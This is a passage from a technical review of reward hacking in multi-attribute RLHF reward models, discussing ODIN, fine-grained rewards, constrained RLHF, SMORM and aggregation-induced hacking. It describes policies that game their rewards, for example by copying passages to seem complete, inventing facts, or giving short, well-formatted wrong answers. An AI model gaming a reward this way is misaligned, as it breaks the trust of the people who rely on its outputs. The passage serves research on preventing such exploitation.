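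Scoring an attribute separately does not automatically reduce its effect on the reward. In the GPT-3.5 version for HH-RLHF, length has a fitted weight of +0.101, compared with 0.187 for factual correctness. The features are on a common scale, so an answer one standard deviation longer than average gains about half as much as an answer one standard deviation more factual. The regression learned this weight from preferences, so any bias towards long answers in them would carry over to the reward unless a developer noticed the weight and changed it.

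### Taking length out of the reward

*ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, applies the argument to length alone. It needs no attribute ratings because a program can count the tokens in a response. Its reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same language model. During training, the sum of their two scores has to predict which response people preferred. With q and l for the quality and length scores and L for the number of tokens, an additional loss is

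|correlation(q, L)| − correlation(l, L)

This loss is lowest when the length score correlates perfectly with the token count and the quality score doesn't correlate with it at all. Another term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal, so that the heads use different directions of the hidden state. The team then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score. The discarded head should contain whatever the reward model learned about length from the preference data.

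ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from Open Assistant. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality head, while accuracy on test pairs was nearly the same, at 70.1% and 69.2%.

The results are more mixed when the test pairs are split by length. Where people preferred the longer response, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the ordinary model to 82.4% with the quality head. Where they preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, and these figures imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. One possible reason for the remaining length bias is that ODIN calculates the correlation between score and length across responses to many different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with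 length across a batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question, which a policy can exploit.

Even so, the quality head produced better policies. The team trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value model. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's on 300 open-ended prompts. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the team ran many training settings and compared the best results at each average length. ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards (the original model averaged 220), even though the ordinary model's runs were tuned more extensively and included extra measures such as a penalty for each token. Raising the KL penalty also kept answers short, but it lowered the win rate because the policy stayed close to the original model.

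Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies, and by a larger margin when the answers were longer. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects a bias in GPT-4's evaluations.

The team wanted to evaluate policies trained on real human preferences, so they did not use a gold reward model. They mostly evaluated two checkpoints near the end of each run and the one with the highest reward. The results therefore compare finished policies and don't show whether quality would fall under more optimization pressure. When Zhang and colleagues later used PPO to train a policy against ODIN on prompts from a different source, the policy's gold score fell.

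### Training on several rewards

Wu and colleagues tested the argument with three separate reward models rather than three heads. The policy, a T5 model, answered questions using supplied passages. One reward model gave each clause +1 or −1 for relevance, another did the same for the factual accuracy of each sentence, and a third scored the completeness of the whole answer. They used PPO to train the policy on the sum of these rewards, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. For comparison, they trained a second policy on a single-score reward model built from the same workers' overall preferences.

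Workers then judged answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages in the answers from the policy with three rewards. They rated its answers more complete than the other policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The policy trained on overall preferences made more relevance errors than the model it started from, which fits the argument, since its single score went up while one quality got worse. But when the workers compared the answers overall, they preferred the three-reward policy on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other policy on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference.

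The two policies differed in the timing of their rewards as well as in the number of attributes. The preference reward came once, at the end of an answer, while two of the three attribute rewards came throughout it and so indicated where the errors were. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, with toxicity as the only attribute. Scoring every sentence instead of the whole text lowered the toxicity of the output from 0.130 to 0.081, on a scale from 0 to 1. More frequent rewards may also explain some of the improvement in question answering.

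A more direct test was to remove one reward at a time. The relevance and factuality columns below give the share of clauses or sentences that the corresponding reward model predicted to be error-free. Completeness is an average score without a fixed range, and length is relative to the policy trained on all three rewards.

| Rewards in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
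| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 100 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 176 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 77 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 92 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy learned to copy large amounts of text from the passages, which made its answers very long and very "complete". Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly, ignored the passages and made up facts. This is good evidence that scoring one attribute separately can block an easy way of raising the score for another. It also shows that the protection covers only the attributes that are scored.

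Most of these numbers are proxy scores, because they come from the reward models used to train the policies. One independent measure, overlap with human-written answers, is consistent with the proxy scores for relevance. It fell from 44.3 to 38.5 when the team removed the relevance reward. But Wu and colleagues did not track a gold score during training.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues tested the approach on a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. They used the goodness score, a weighted sum of the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Besides PPO and SteerLM 2.0, they tried iterative DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. For each prompt, they scored ten responses with the reward model and paired the highest with the lowest.

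| Policy | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 1,514 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 1,472 |

Every method improved the MT Bench score, and none made the answers longer, even though the goodness score doesn't penalize verbosity. This fits the claim that scoring verbosity separately keeps length out of the other scores. However, PPO ran for only 64 steps, and the team used MT Bench to help choose the checkpoint.

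PPO also lowered the TruthfulQA score by four points, even though correctness has the largest weight in the reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the HelpSteer2 prompts contain few multiple-choice questions, the format this version of the test uses. If so, the policy may have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions without becoming less truthful in its own writing. The higher TruthfulQA score for iterative DPO is weak evidence about the reward model, since nearly all of the gain came from an earlier round of DPO on human helpfulness ratings.

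These results again compare finished policies, and Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on a single-score reward model as a baseline. The results show that a multi-attribute reward model can be used to train a good policy, but not that it resists reward hacking better than a single-score model would.

### How a sum lets one attribute pay for another

Except for ODIN, all of these reward models add their attribute scores together, and a sum does not demand a good result on every attribute. Suppose that annotators give these ratings to two answers, one wrong but fluent and long, the other right and short:

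| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, fluent, long | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Right, short | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The wrong answer scores three points lower on correctness and two lower on helpfulness, but five points higher on verbosity and complexity combined, so both answers have the same mean rating. Training a policy on that mean would not favor the right answer, even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly.

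Subtracting verbosity instead of adding it gives totals of 6 for the wrong answer and 12 for the right one. With the weights that Wang and colleagues published for their 70B reward model, the wrong answer scores 3.95 and the right one 7.75. The attribute scores are the same in all these calculations, so the protection comes from the aggregation rule and the signs of its weights.

A negative weight on verbosity addresses only one kind of trade-off between attributes. Under the goodness score, losing a point on correctness lowers the total by 0.8, but gaining a point each on helpfulness and coherence raises it by 1.1. Careful annotators would seldom rate a less correct answer as more helpful, but the reward model only predicts their ratings, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. The earlier calculation required all three scores to be wrong for a bad answer to succeed, but when the scores are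 summed, one that is far too high may be enough.

Linear heads make it easier for a policy to offset low scores on some attributes with high scores on others, because their scores have no upper limit. A linear head can predict 5 or 6 for coherence even though annotators can't rate it above 4. The policy can then earn further reward on an attribute that is already as good as the scale allows.

Wu and colleagues saw trade-offs of this kind during training. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. The final balance depended on the weights. When they doubled the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences predicted to be factual dropped from 86% to 76%.

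Some trade-offs are reasonable, since many readers would give up a little detail for a clearer answer. Wu and colleagues present adjustable weights as an advantage for this reason. But a weighted sum uses the same trade-off everywhere, so the policy can make up for a given loss of correctness with the same gain in another attribute, whether the answer is already wrong or has only a minor slip.

### Thresholds instead of sums

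In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) propose treating each attribute as a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. They argue that each reward is a useful guide only up to a certain value, which they call its proxy point.

They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of a gold score, they used the average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and diversity. When PPO maximised either reward on its own, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

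The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also affects the other. When the team fitted a surface to the evaluation scores, the surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points they had found separately. A developer who looks for each attribute's threshold in isolation may therefore choose the wrong thresholds. Stopping training early doesn't solve this, because the rewards can pass their proxy points at different times.

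In one version of their method, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while its average score on each reward, v_i, reaches a threshold, θ_i. Training maximises

−KL + Σ_i μ_i (v_i − θ_i)

and adjusts each weight μ_i as it goes. After each update, the weight changes by a small multiple of θ_i − v_i. Suppose the threshold for correctness is 3, the policy currently averages 2.4 and the multiple is 0.1. The weight on correctness then rises by 0.06, and it goes on rising until the average reaches 3. A higher coherence score can't make up for the shortfall permanently, as it can in a fixed sum.

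When a score is above its threshold, an "at least θ_i" constraint lets the attribute's weight fall to zero but no further, so the score may rise past its proxy point while the policy improves on other attributes. With an "exactly θ_i" constraint, the weight can become negative and push the score back down.

The weights have to keep changing during training for this to work. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same kind of constrained objective but fixes the weights in advance, and shows that the policy then maximises an ordinary weighted sum. In the formula above, a fixed μ_i makes μ_i θ_i a constant, so the threshold θ_i has no effect on what the policy learns. A high score on one attribute can then make up for a low score on another again.

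Moskovitz and colleagues report that their method kept each reward within the range where it was a good guide, which improved the policies' evaluation scores. They also developed a version that finds the thresholds during a single training run by periodically checking the evaluation score and adjusting the targets.

This supports the reply to the compensation problem, with two reservations about the method. It needs a trusted judge to locate the thresholds, so some of its robustness comes from consulting that judge during development. The thresholds also apply to the policy's average score and not to each response, so very good answers can still compensate for bad ones, even though coherence can no longer compensate for poor correctness. For example, a policy meets a correctness threshold of 3 if half of its answers score 4 and half score 2.

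The rewards tested so far also differ from the multi-attribute reward models in this field. Moskovitz and colleagues used a small policy and two automatic measures of similarity to a reference reply, neither of which was trained on people's attribute ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, but one with a single overall score. That experiment tests whether stopping at a threshold helps, but not whether separate thresholds for correctness, coherence and verbosity would protect a policy better than a well-chosen sum of their scores.

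## The view that attribute training improves the single score

Attribute ratings could also protect a policy that is trained only on the preference score. A reward model that has to predict correctness, coherence and verbosity must carry information about all three in its hidden state. A preference score calculated from that hidden state might then be harder for the policy to exploit than one from a model trained only on human preferences.

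Most of the evidence for this view comes from SMORM, the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model, which Zhang and colleagues described in a July 2025 preprint and presented at ICLR 2026. The figures below are from the preprint, which has the same abstract as the ICLR version.

The SMORM team expected attribute scores to make reward hacking harder, but there were few good ratings to train on. HelpSteer2 has only about 20,000 rated responses, and collecting many more the same way would be expensive. Preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, so attribute-only reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than single-score ones. Averaging the scores of one model of each kind would require running two large networks on every response, and the weaker model would make the average less accurate. SMORM instead trains one network on both kinds of data.

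### One network with two heads

The two heads share a language model, which researchers call the backbone. From its hidden state, f, the preference head calculates one score, r_s = w_S · f, and the attribute head calculates one score per attribute, r_k = w_k · f. The loss adds a Bradley–Terry term for a preference pair to a squared-error term for a rated response:

L = −log σ(r_s(preferred) − r_s(rejected)) + Σ_k (r_k − rating_k)²

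Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability. With the losses from the earlier examples, 0.31 for a pair and 0.74 for a rated response, the total would be 1.05. Both terms adjust the backbone, but only the preference term adjusts w_S and only the rating term adjusts the attribute weights. The two datasets need not share any responses.

Zhang and colleagues use the trained model in three ways:

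- SMORM-F returns the preference score.
- SMORM-L returns the mean of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M averages the preference score and the attribute scores.

SMORM-F matters most for this view because, after training, it is an ordinary single-score reward model with one list of weights. If it does better than a model trained on the same preferences alone, the attribute ratings must have improved the backbone.

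A weakness of SMORM-L, as of any plain mean, is that verbosity counts as much as correctness. In SMORM-M, the attributes' influence also depends on scale, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. If two responses differ by 4 points on the preference head and by 0.4 on the attribute mean, the one with the higher preference-head score ranks higher even if its attribute mean is lower.

### Training a policy against SMORM

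The main experiment tests the reward models out of distribution. All of them were built on the small open model Gemma 2B and trained on Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 preference pairs that the company Skywork selected from public datasets. SMORM also learned attributes from HelpSteer2. The policy, another copy of Gemma 2B, answered prompts from a different source, a large preference collection called Unified-Feedback. PPO used 20,000 examples from this collection for one epoch, with no KL penalty. Best-of-n used 1,000 held-out examples, with n up to 405. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

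Skywork lists HelpSteer2 among the sources of its pairs, and Zhang's team kept only the rated responses that also appear in Skywork80K. The comparison between SMORM and an ordinary single-score model is therefore unusually well controlled, because both were trained on the same responses and only SMORM was also trained on the ratings.

The other baselines were ODIN, which separates length from quality, a separately trained pair of models (one single-score, one attribute-only) whose scores the team combined, and GRM. GRM is a single-score reward model that keeps practising text generation while it learns preferences, which is supposed to help it generalise. The gold scores moved as follows:

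| Reward | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separately trained pair | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the ordinary single-score model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose further than any baseline | Rose further than any baseline |

SMORM-F and SMORM-M performed about equally well, which fits the idea that the attribute scores are unnecessary after training. The same result could also occur if the preference scores were spread more widely than the attribute scores and dominated SMORM-M's average.

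The only evidence here on including an independent model's attribute scores in the reward comes from the separately trained pair, and it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues describe the pair as better than GRM and ODIN, two published remedies for reward hacking, under both methods, but worse than the ordinary single-score model in best-of-n. This implies that the ordinary model, which has no such remedy, also did better than GRM and ODIN in best-of-n.

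The pair's results may be uneven because best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy already writes. Accurate ranking matters most there, and the attribute-only model ranked poorly. PPO without a KL penalty can move the policy much further from its starting point, where adding a second model's score helps more. But averaging any two reward models can cancel some of their errors, so without a pair of single-score models for comparison, the PPO result doesn't show that the second model had to predict attributes.

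None of these experiments trained the policy on attribute scores alone, whether from SMORM-L or a separate model. They therefore don't test the claim Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their work, that a policy rewarded only with attribute scores has to improve on every attribute.

### Prompts from the same source, and a larger reward model

SMORM also did well when the reward models were trained on 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the same source as the test prompts. Under PPO, the gold score rose slowly and then fell for the ordinary reward model, rose quickly and then fell for GRM, and kept rising for SMORM-F and SMORM-M. In best-of-n with Gemma 2B, it fell for the ordinary model, levelled off for GRM and rose for SMORM.

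The team then repeated the out-of-distribution experiment with reward models built on Mistral 7B, a stronger base, and kept the 2B policy. This time, neither the ordinary model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking, so there was no clear fall in the gold score for attribute training to prevent. SMORM still reached higher gold scores, and its lead over GRM was wider than in the in-distribution runs.

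The difference in training data also complicates the paper's claim that unfamiliar prompts are the harder test. The out-of-distribution reward models learned from about 80,000 carefully selected preference pairs, while the in-distribution ones learned from 20,000 pairs from a general collection. More and better data may have done more to prevent hacking than familiar prompts did.

As a check on the gold model, the team asked GPT-4o to compare answers from PPO-trained policies on 500 Unified-Feedback prompts:

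| Preference data and ratings | Wins against ordinary single score | Wins against GRM |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 65.7% |

Ties were below 1%, and with 500 prompts these margins are far too large to be chance. However, the reward models in this test had learned preferences from Unified-Feedback, so the win rates don't measure performance on unfamiliar prompts. GPT-4o's instructions also included rating the "level of detail", which may have helped longer answers, and the comparison does not adjust for length.

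### Another explanation for the gain

The ratings might help for a reason unrelated to correctness or coherence. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify excessive variation in the size of hidden states as the main source of overoptimisation in Bradley–Terry reward models. The size, or norm, of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

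A network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can lower that loss by producing larger hidden states. The loss for a correctly ranked pair always falls as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.0067 at 5 points to 0.000045 at 10 points. Scaling up the hidden states can widen this gap without adding any information about the responses.

Attribute regression penalizes growth in the hidden states. If a hidden state doubles in size, every attribute score doubles too, so a correct prediction of 3 becomes 6, giving a squared error of 9. Training on SMORM's ratings may therefore make the preference score more robust by keeping the size of hidden states steady, whatever the ratings measure.

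A developer could test this by shuffling the ratings among the responses before training, which would keep the numbers in the same range but make them meaningless. If SMORM-F stayed just as robust, the attributes would not be the cause. Replacing the five ratings with one overall rating would test whether several attributes are necessary. The preprint contains neither experiment. The comparison with GRM is limited evidence that the kind of extra task matters, because GRM also trains the backbone on an extra task and did worse than SMORM. But GRM's extra task is text generation, which doesn't tie hidden states to a fixed numerical range as regression does.

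### Theorem 1: a floor under the attribute mean

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM-F does about as well as SMORM-M. If r_m is the mean attribute score, then for every response

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

where c and ε are fixed for a given reward model. The constant c is positive if the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score. Suppose that c = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and a response has a preference score of 3. Its attribute mean is then at least 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The team concludes that a policy can't earn a high preference score while neglecting the attributes, even if the attribute head plays no part in the reward.

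With ε = 4, the same response is guaranteed only an attribute mean above −2.5. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on the size of ε, since the proof assumes ratings centred on zero, which would put 1.3 well above average and −2.5 far below it.

The proof is short in outline. Both scores multiply the same hidden state by a list of weights. Let w̄ be the average of the attribute head's lists. It is always possible to write

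w̄ = c · w_S + e

where e is whatever remains after subtracting c copies of the preference weights. Multiplying both sides by f gives r_m = c · r_s + e · f. The proof assumes that hidden states can't exceed a certain size, so e · f can't fall below some limit, and that limit is −ε.

These steps would work without joint training, for any two linear heads on the same network and any value of c, provided ε is large enough. The paper argues that c drops to zero without a trained attribute head, but this is only because there are then no attribute scores to compare. The inequality would also hold if a developer froze an ordinary single-score model and fitted an attribute head afterwards, as the ArmoRM team did.

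The preprint gives no measured value for c or ε. Its formula for ε divides by the square root of a number that measures how much preferred and rejected responses differ in the direction where they differ least. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so the responses probably hardly differ in at least one direction. If the number under the square root is 0.0001, the division multiplies ε by 100. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that both produce weights that point in the same direction. That is true if the differences between hidden states are normally distributed, but not in general.

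A higher floor on the attribute mean does not guarantee a higher mean, even when ε is small. The remainder e · f can be positive or negative, so r_m can lie anywhere from c · r_s − ε to c · r_s + ε. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a response with a preference score of 3 has an attribute mean between 0.5 and 2.5, and a response with a preference score of 2 has one between 0 and 2. The response with the lower preference score could easily be better on the attributes. A higher preference score guarantees a higher attribute mean only when the two preference scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 points here.

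The more basic problem is that r_m and r_s are both predictions by the same reward model. The theorem limits how far its two heads can disagree, but not how far either can be from the truth. Suppose the policy finds a fluent, false answer with a preference score of 3. If ε is small, the attribute head must also score it highly. A tight bound would make the attribute head useless for catching the preference head's mistakes.

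Nor is r_m the same as quality, since higher verbosity and complexity scores can keep it above the floor while correctness falls.

### Theorem 2: more labels, less error

Theorem 1 takes the hidden state as given, so it can't show that attribute ratings improve the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues try to show this with a second theorem, which states that joint training gives each head a lower expected squared error than training that head alone.

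They first show how squared error in the scores limits the error in predicted preferences. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so a one-point error in a score difference changes the predicted probability by at most 0.25. They use this to show that the average error in predicted preference probabilities is at most ¼√(2·MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. If the scores are typically off by half a point, the MSE is 0.25 and the probabilities are off by at most 18 percentage points on average.

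The argument for Theorem 2 then treats ratings and preferences as measurements of the same thing. Suppose someone measures a length with an instrument whose error variance is 1, and again with one whose error variance is 4. The best weighted average gives the first measurement a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and its error variance is 0.8, which is lower than the first measurement's alone. In the theorem, the backbone's parameters take the place of the length. Each set of labels adds Fisher information about the parameters, which reduces the uncertainty in them and therefore in the scores.

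Suppose the worse instrument in the example also reads 3 units too long. The weighted average is then 0.6 units too long, and its expected squared error is 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16, which is worse than using the good instrument alone. Theorem 2 rules this out by assuming that systematic error vanishes with enough data. But if annotators overrate the correctness of confident answers, collecting more ratings won't remove this bias.

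The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning it describes the limit as the number of labels goes to infinity. A 2-billion-parameter network trained on some 80,000 pairs and at most 100,000 attribute ratings is far from that limit. It has far fewer labels than parameters, so the information matrix that the proof inverts has no inverse. Sun and colleagues derive how fast the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate for ordinary Bradley–Terry models, but Theorem 2 gives no such rate for joint training.

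The proof makes two further assumptions about how the labels combine. It adds up the information from each head as though the errors in different labels were independent, although the paper's set-up allows them to be correlated. It also assumes the best possible balance between the two kinds of data, whereas SMORM weights them equally. The paper's tests show that this balance matters. Multiplying the weight on the attribute term by 10 made SMORM-F slightly worse on RewardBench than the ordinary single-score model. At a weight of 0.01, SMORM-L did slightly worse than the attribute-only model. Joint training helped both heads at weights of 0.1 and 1, so the benefit doesn't require a precisely tuned weight.

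For reward hacking, the most important omission is a policy trained on the reward model. A reward model can have a lower average error on ordinary responses and still make very large errors on a few unusual ones, and optimising a policy against it tends to produce those responses.

### Accuracy on fixed responses

On RewardBench, joint training improved both heads in all four main comparisons:

| Base model and data | Single-score model | SMORM-F | Attribute-only model | SMORM-L |
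|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger data | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2B, smaller data | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B, larger data | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, smaller data | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The larger dataset combines 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs with UltraFeedback's ratings, and the smaller one combines 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2's ratings. In every row, preference training helped the attribute head more than attribute training helped the preference head. SMORM-F beat the best version of GRM by 0.3 to 1.5 points, a much smaller lead than it had over the ordinary model.

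SMORM learned from more responses than either baseline in these comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text rather than the kind of label. An appendix reports tests with Llama 3.2 3B that better separate these effects. When the training data was Skywork80K and only the HelpSteer2 responses already in it, SMORM-F reached 69.6% accuracy, against 65.8% for the ordinary model. In another test, the team turned UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs and trained on both versions. SMORM-F scored 56.4%, against 52.9% for the ordinary model.

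The gain therefore remains when the responses are the same, but the baselines are weak. Guessing would score 50%. Elsewhere in the paper, 90.9% is the score of a public GRM reward model with the same 3B Llama base, which was trained on different data with a different recipe. It is unclear whether attribute ratings would still add three or four points to a reward model that good.

SMORM-F also did better on preference data from unfamiliar sources. Trained on 400,000 pairs, it correctly ranked 83.2% of pairs on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary model and 79.6% for GRM. On human comparisons of MT Bench answers, it scored 73.4%, the same as GRM and slightly below the 73.7% of an ensemble of three single-score models.

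### A 7B model against a 70B model

According to its abstract, SMORM lets a 7B model outperform a 70B one. On RewardBench, SMORM-L on Mistral 7B scores 89.0%, and NVIDIA's Llama 3 70B model, trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, scores 88.8%. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, three times the difference between the two scores.

The 7B model also had the advantage of a gate trained on preference pairs, while the 70B model used fixed weights and had no such pairs. With joint training alone on the same data, SMORM-L on Mistral 7B scored 79.9% in the earlier table, nine points below the 70B model. It reached 89.0% when the team replaced the plain mean with a gating network like ArmoRM's and trained the gate on the 40,000 preference pairs.

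The preprint also reports that an 8B version, which learned preferences from Skywork80K, matched ArmoRM at 90.4% with far less training data. Skywork's own 8B reward model, a conventional single-score model from the same Llama 3.1 family, scores 93.1% in another of the paper's tables. A single-score model could therefore do better, but this compares SMORM's attribute head with Skywork's preference head, so it doesn't show that attribute training failed to help at this size. Other models had scored higher still on RewardBench. *reWordBench*, which appeared in March 2025, describes reward models with 95% accuracy or more that small changes to the input could still mislead.

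### Why attribute-only models do badly on RM-Bench

RM-Bench has three tasks. In the Easy task, the better answer is detailed and the worse one is short. In the Normal task, both have the same style. In the Hard task, the better answer is short and the worse one is detailed.

Zhang and colleagues compared two public multi-attribute models, ArmoRM and NVIDIA's 340B model, with seven that they class as single-score. The multi-attribute models scored 82.5% and 81.0% on Easy, where the others ranged from 82.2% to 89.9%. On Normal, they scored 70.8% and 71.4%, just below the others' lowest score of 71.5%. But NVIDIA's model had the highest score on Hard, at 56.1%.

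The team blames the style attributes. On Easy, a penalty for verbosity can outweigh better content. Suppose the right answer scores 0.3 points higher on both helpfulness and correctness, 0.5 higher on complexity and 2 higher on verbosity. Under the weights for NVIDIA's 70B model, it gains 0.435 for quality and 0.275 for complexity but loses 0.8 for verbosity, and ends up 0.09 behind. On Normal, the two answers should get the same style scores, but prediction errors make them differ at random, which can also put the wrong answer ahead.

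To check this, the team trained an attribute-only model on HelpSteer2 and subtracted the worse answer's scores from the better answer's. They did the same for a SMORM trained on HelpSteer2 and 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs. The table gives the average normalised differences for three of the five attributes.

| Model and task | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-only, Easy | −0.11 | −0.32 | 0.05 |
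| Attribute-only, Normal | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribute-only, Hard | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| SMORM, Easy | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| SMORM, Normal | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| SMORM, Hard | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The figures support the point about random style differences. On Normal, the variance of the complexity difference fell from 1.29 in the attribute-only model to 0.11 in SMORM, and the variance of the verbosity difference fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

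They also show a more serious failure that the paper's explanation omits. The attribute-only model's correctness score was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones on Normal, and it was lower for right answers on Easy. The verbosity difference on Easy was only 0.05, so a verbosity penalty can hardly explain the failure there. The model couldn't recognise correct answers, and preference training greatly improved this.

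On average, SMORM's verbosity head gives detailed answers lower verbosity scores than short ones. The longer answer is the better one on Easy and the worse one on Hard, but its average verbosity score is lower on both. Joint training made the ranking more accurate here, but at least one attribute score no longer measured what its name suggests.

### Attribute scores during policy training

To explain why ordinary reward models fail, Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute head to score responses from the out-of-distribution PPO runs. As the policy trained on the ordinary single-score model, its complexity and verbosity scores rose while its helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores fell. When the policy trained on SMORM-F, all five scores rose. The researchers present this as improvement on every attribute.

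The result for the ordinary model is the more convincing of the two. The policy trained on that model was never trained against SMORM, so SMORM's attribute head was a somewhat independent measure of its responses. The gold model also gave those responses low scores.

For the policy trained on SMORM-F, the judge and the reward share a backbone, so if the policy exploited a mistake in the hidden state, the attribute scores could rise along with the preference score. Theorem 1 suggests they would if ε is small, whether or not the answers improved. The gold model's rising score is better evidence of improvement, although that model was trained on the same collection that supplied the test prompts. It should therefore be reliable on ordinary answers to those prompts, but not necessarily on the unusual answers that a policy without a KL penalty can learn to write.

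A rise in HelpSteer2's verbosity score isn't an improvement either. If the verbosity head in this run was reversed as it was on RM-Bench, the answers may have become shorter. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a LessWrong post that audits each of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores, argues that a good combined score doesn't validate the individual scores behind it. Human ratings of the same responses, or ratings from an attribute model with its own backbone, would show whether correctness rose.

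## The view that adding scores together creates a new failure

A policy can get worse in training even if every reward it receives is accurate. According to the third view, adding the rewards together is enough to cause this, because training raises the total in the quickest way available, often by increasing whichever reward is easiest to earn. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this aggregation-induced reward hacking.

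The earlier example of a wrong but fluent answer showed that adding scores can give a bad answer as high a total as a good one. On this view, the policy may also settle on a worse answer during training and never reach the best one, even when the best one has the highest total.

### How an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Suppose three rules check each answer to a mathematics problem for correctness, format and length, and each rule gives 1 or 0. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores [1,0,0], while a wrong answer that is well formatted but too long scores [0,1,0]. Both add up to 1, and the training algorithm uses only the total, so it treats them as equally good.

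This would do little harm if the policy soon found answers that earn [1,1,1], since these have the highest total. But a policy can learn a format in a few updates, while learning to solve problems takes much longer. Once most of its answers earn [0,1,1], summing the scores penalizes correct answers in the wrong format. For example, if seven of the eight answers in a GRPO group earn [0,1,1] and one earns [1,0,0], their totals are 2 and 1. The seven wrong answers each get an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65, so the update makes the only correct answer in the group less likely.

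As correct answers become rarer, the policy also has fewer chances to learn from them, because a group with no correct answer carries no information about how to be correct. If all problems are equally hard, 91% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer when 26% of answers are correct, but only 53% do when 9% are correct.

Yuan and colleagues observed this failure in a GRPO run that gave correctness, format and length equal weight. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Answers became much shorter, and the most common result became [0,1,1], a wrong answer with full scores for format and length.

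The length limit probably made short guesses more attractive. The length reward starts to fall at 2,800 tokens and reaches zero at 3,000, where generation stops. A solution cut off at that point has no final answer and no closing format tag, so it loses all three rewards. If a full solution finishes in time 60% of the time and is then correct 90% of the time, its average total is 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.74, while a short, well-formatted guess gets 2 even if it is wrong.

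The table gives average scores, as percentages, on three sets of competition-style problems. The adaptive weights are Yuan and colleagues' remedy.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
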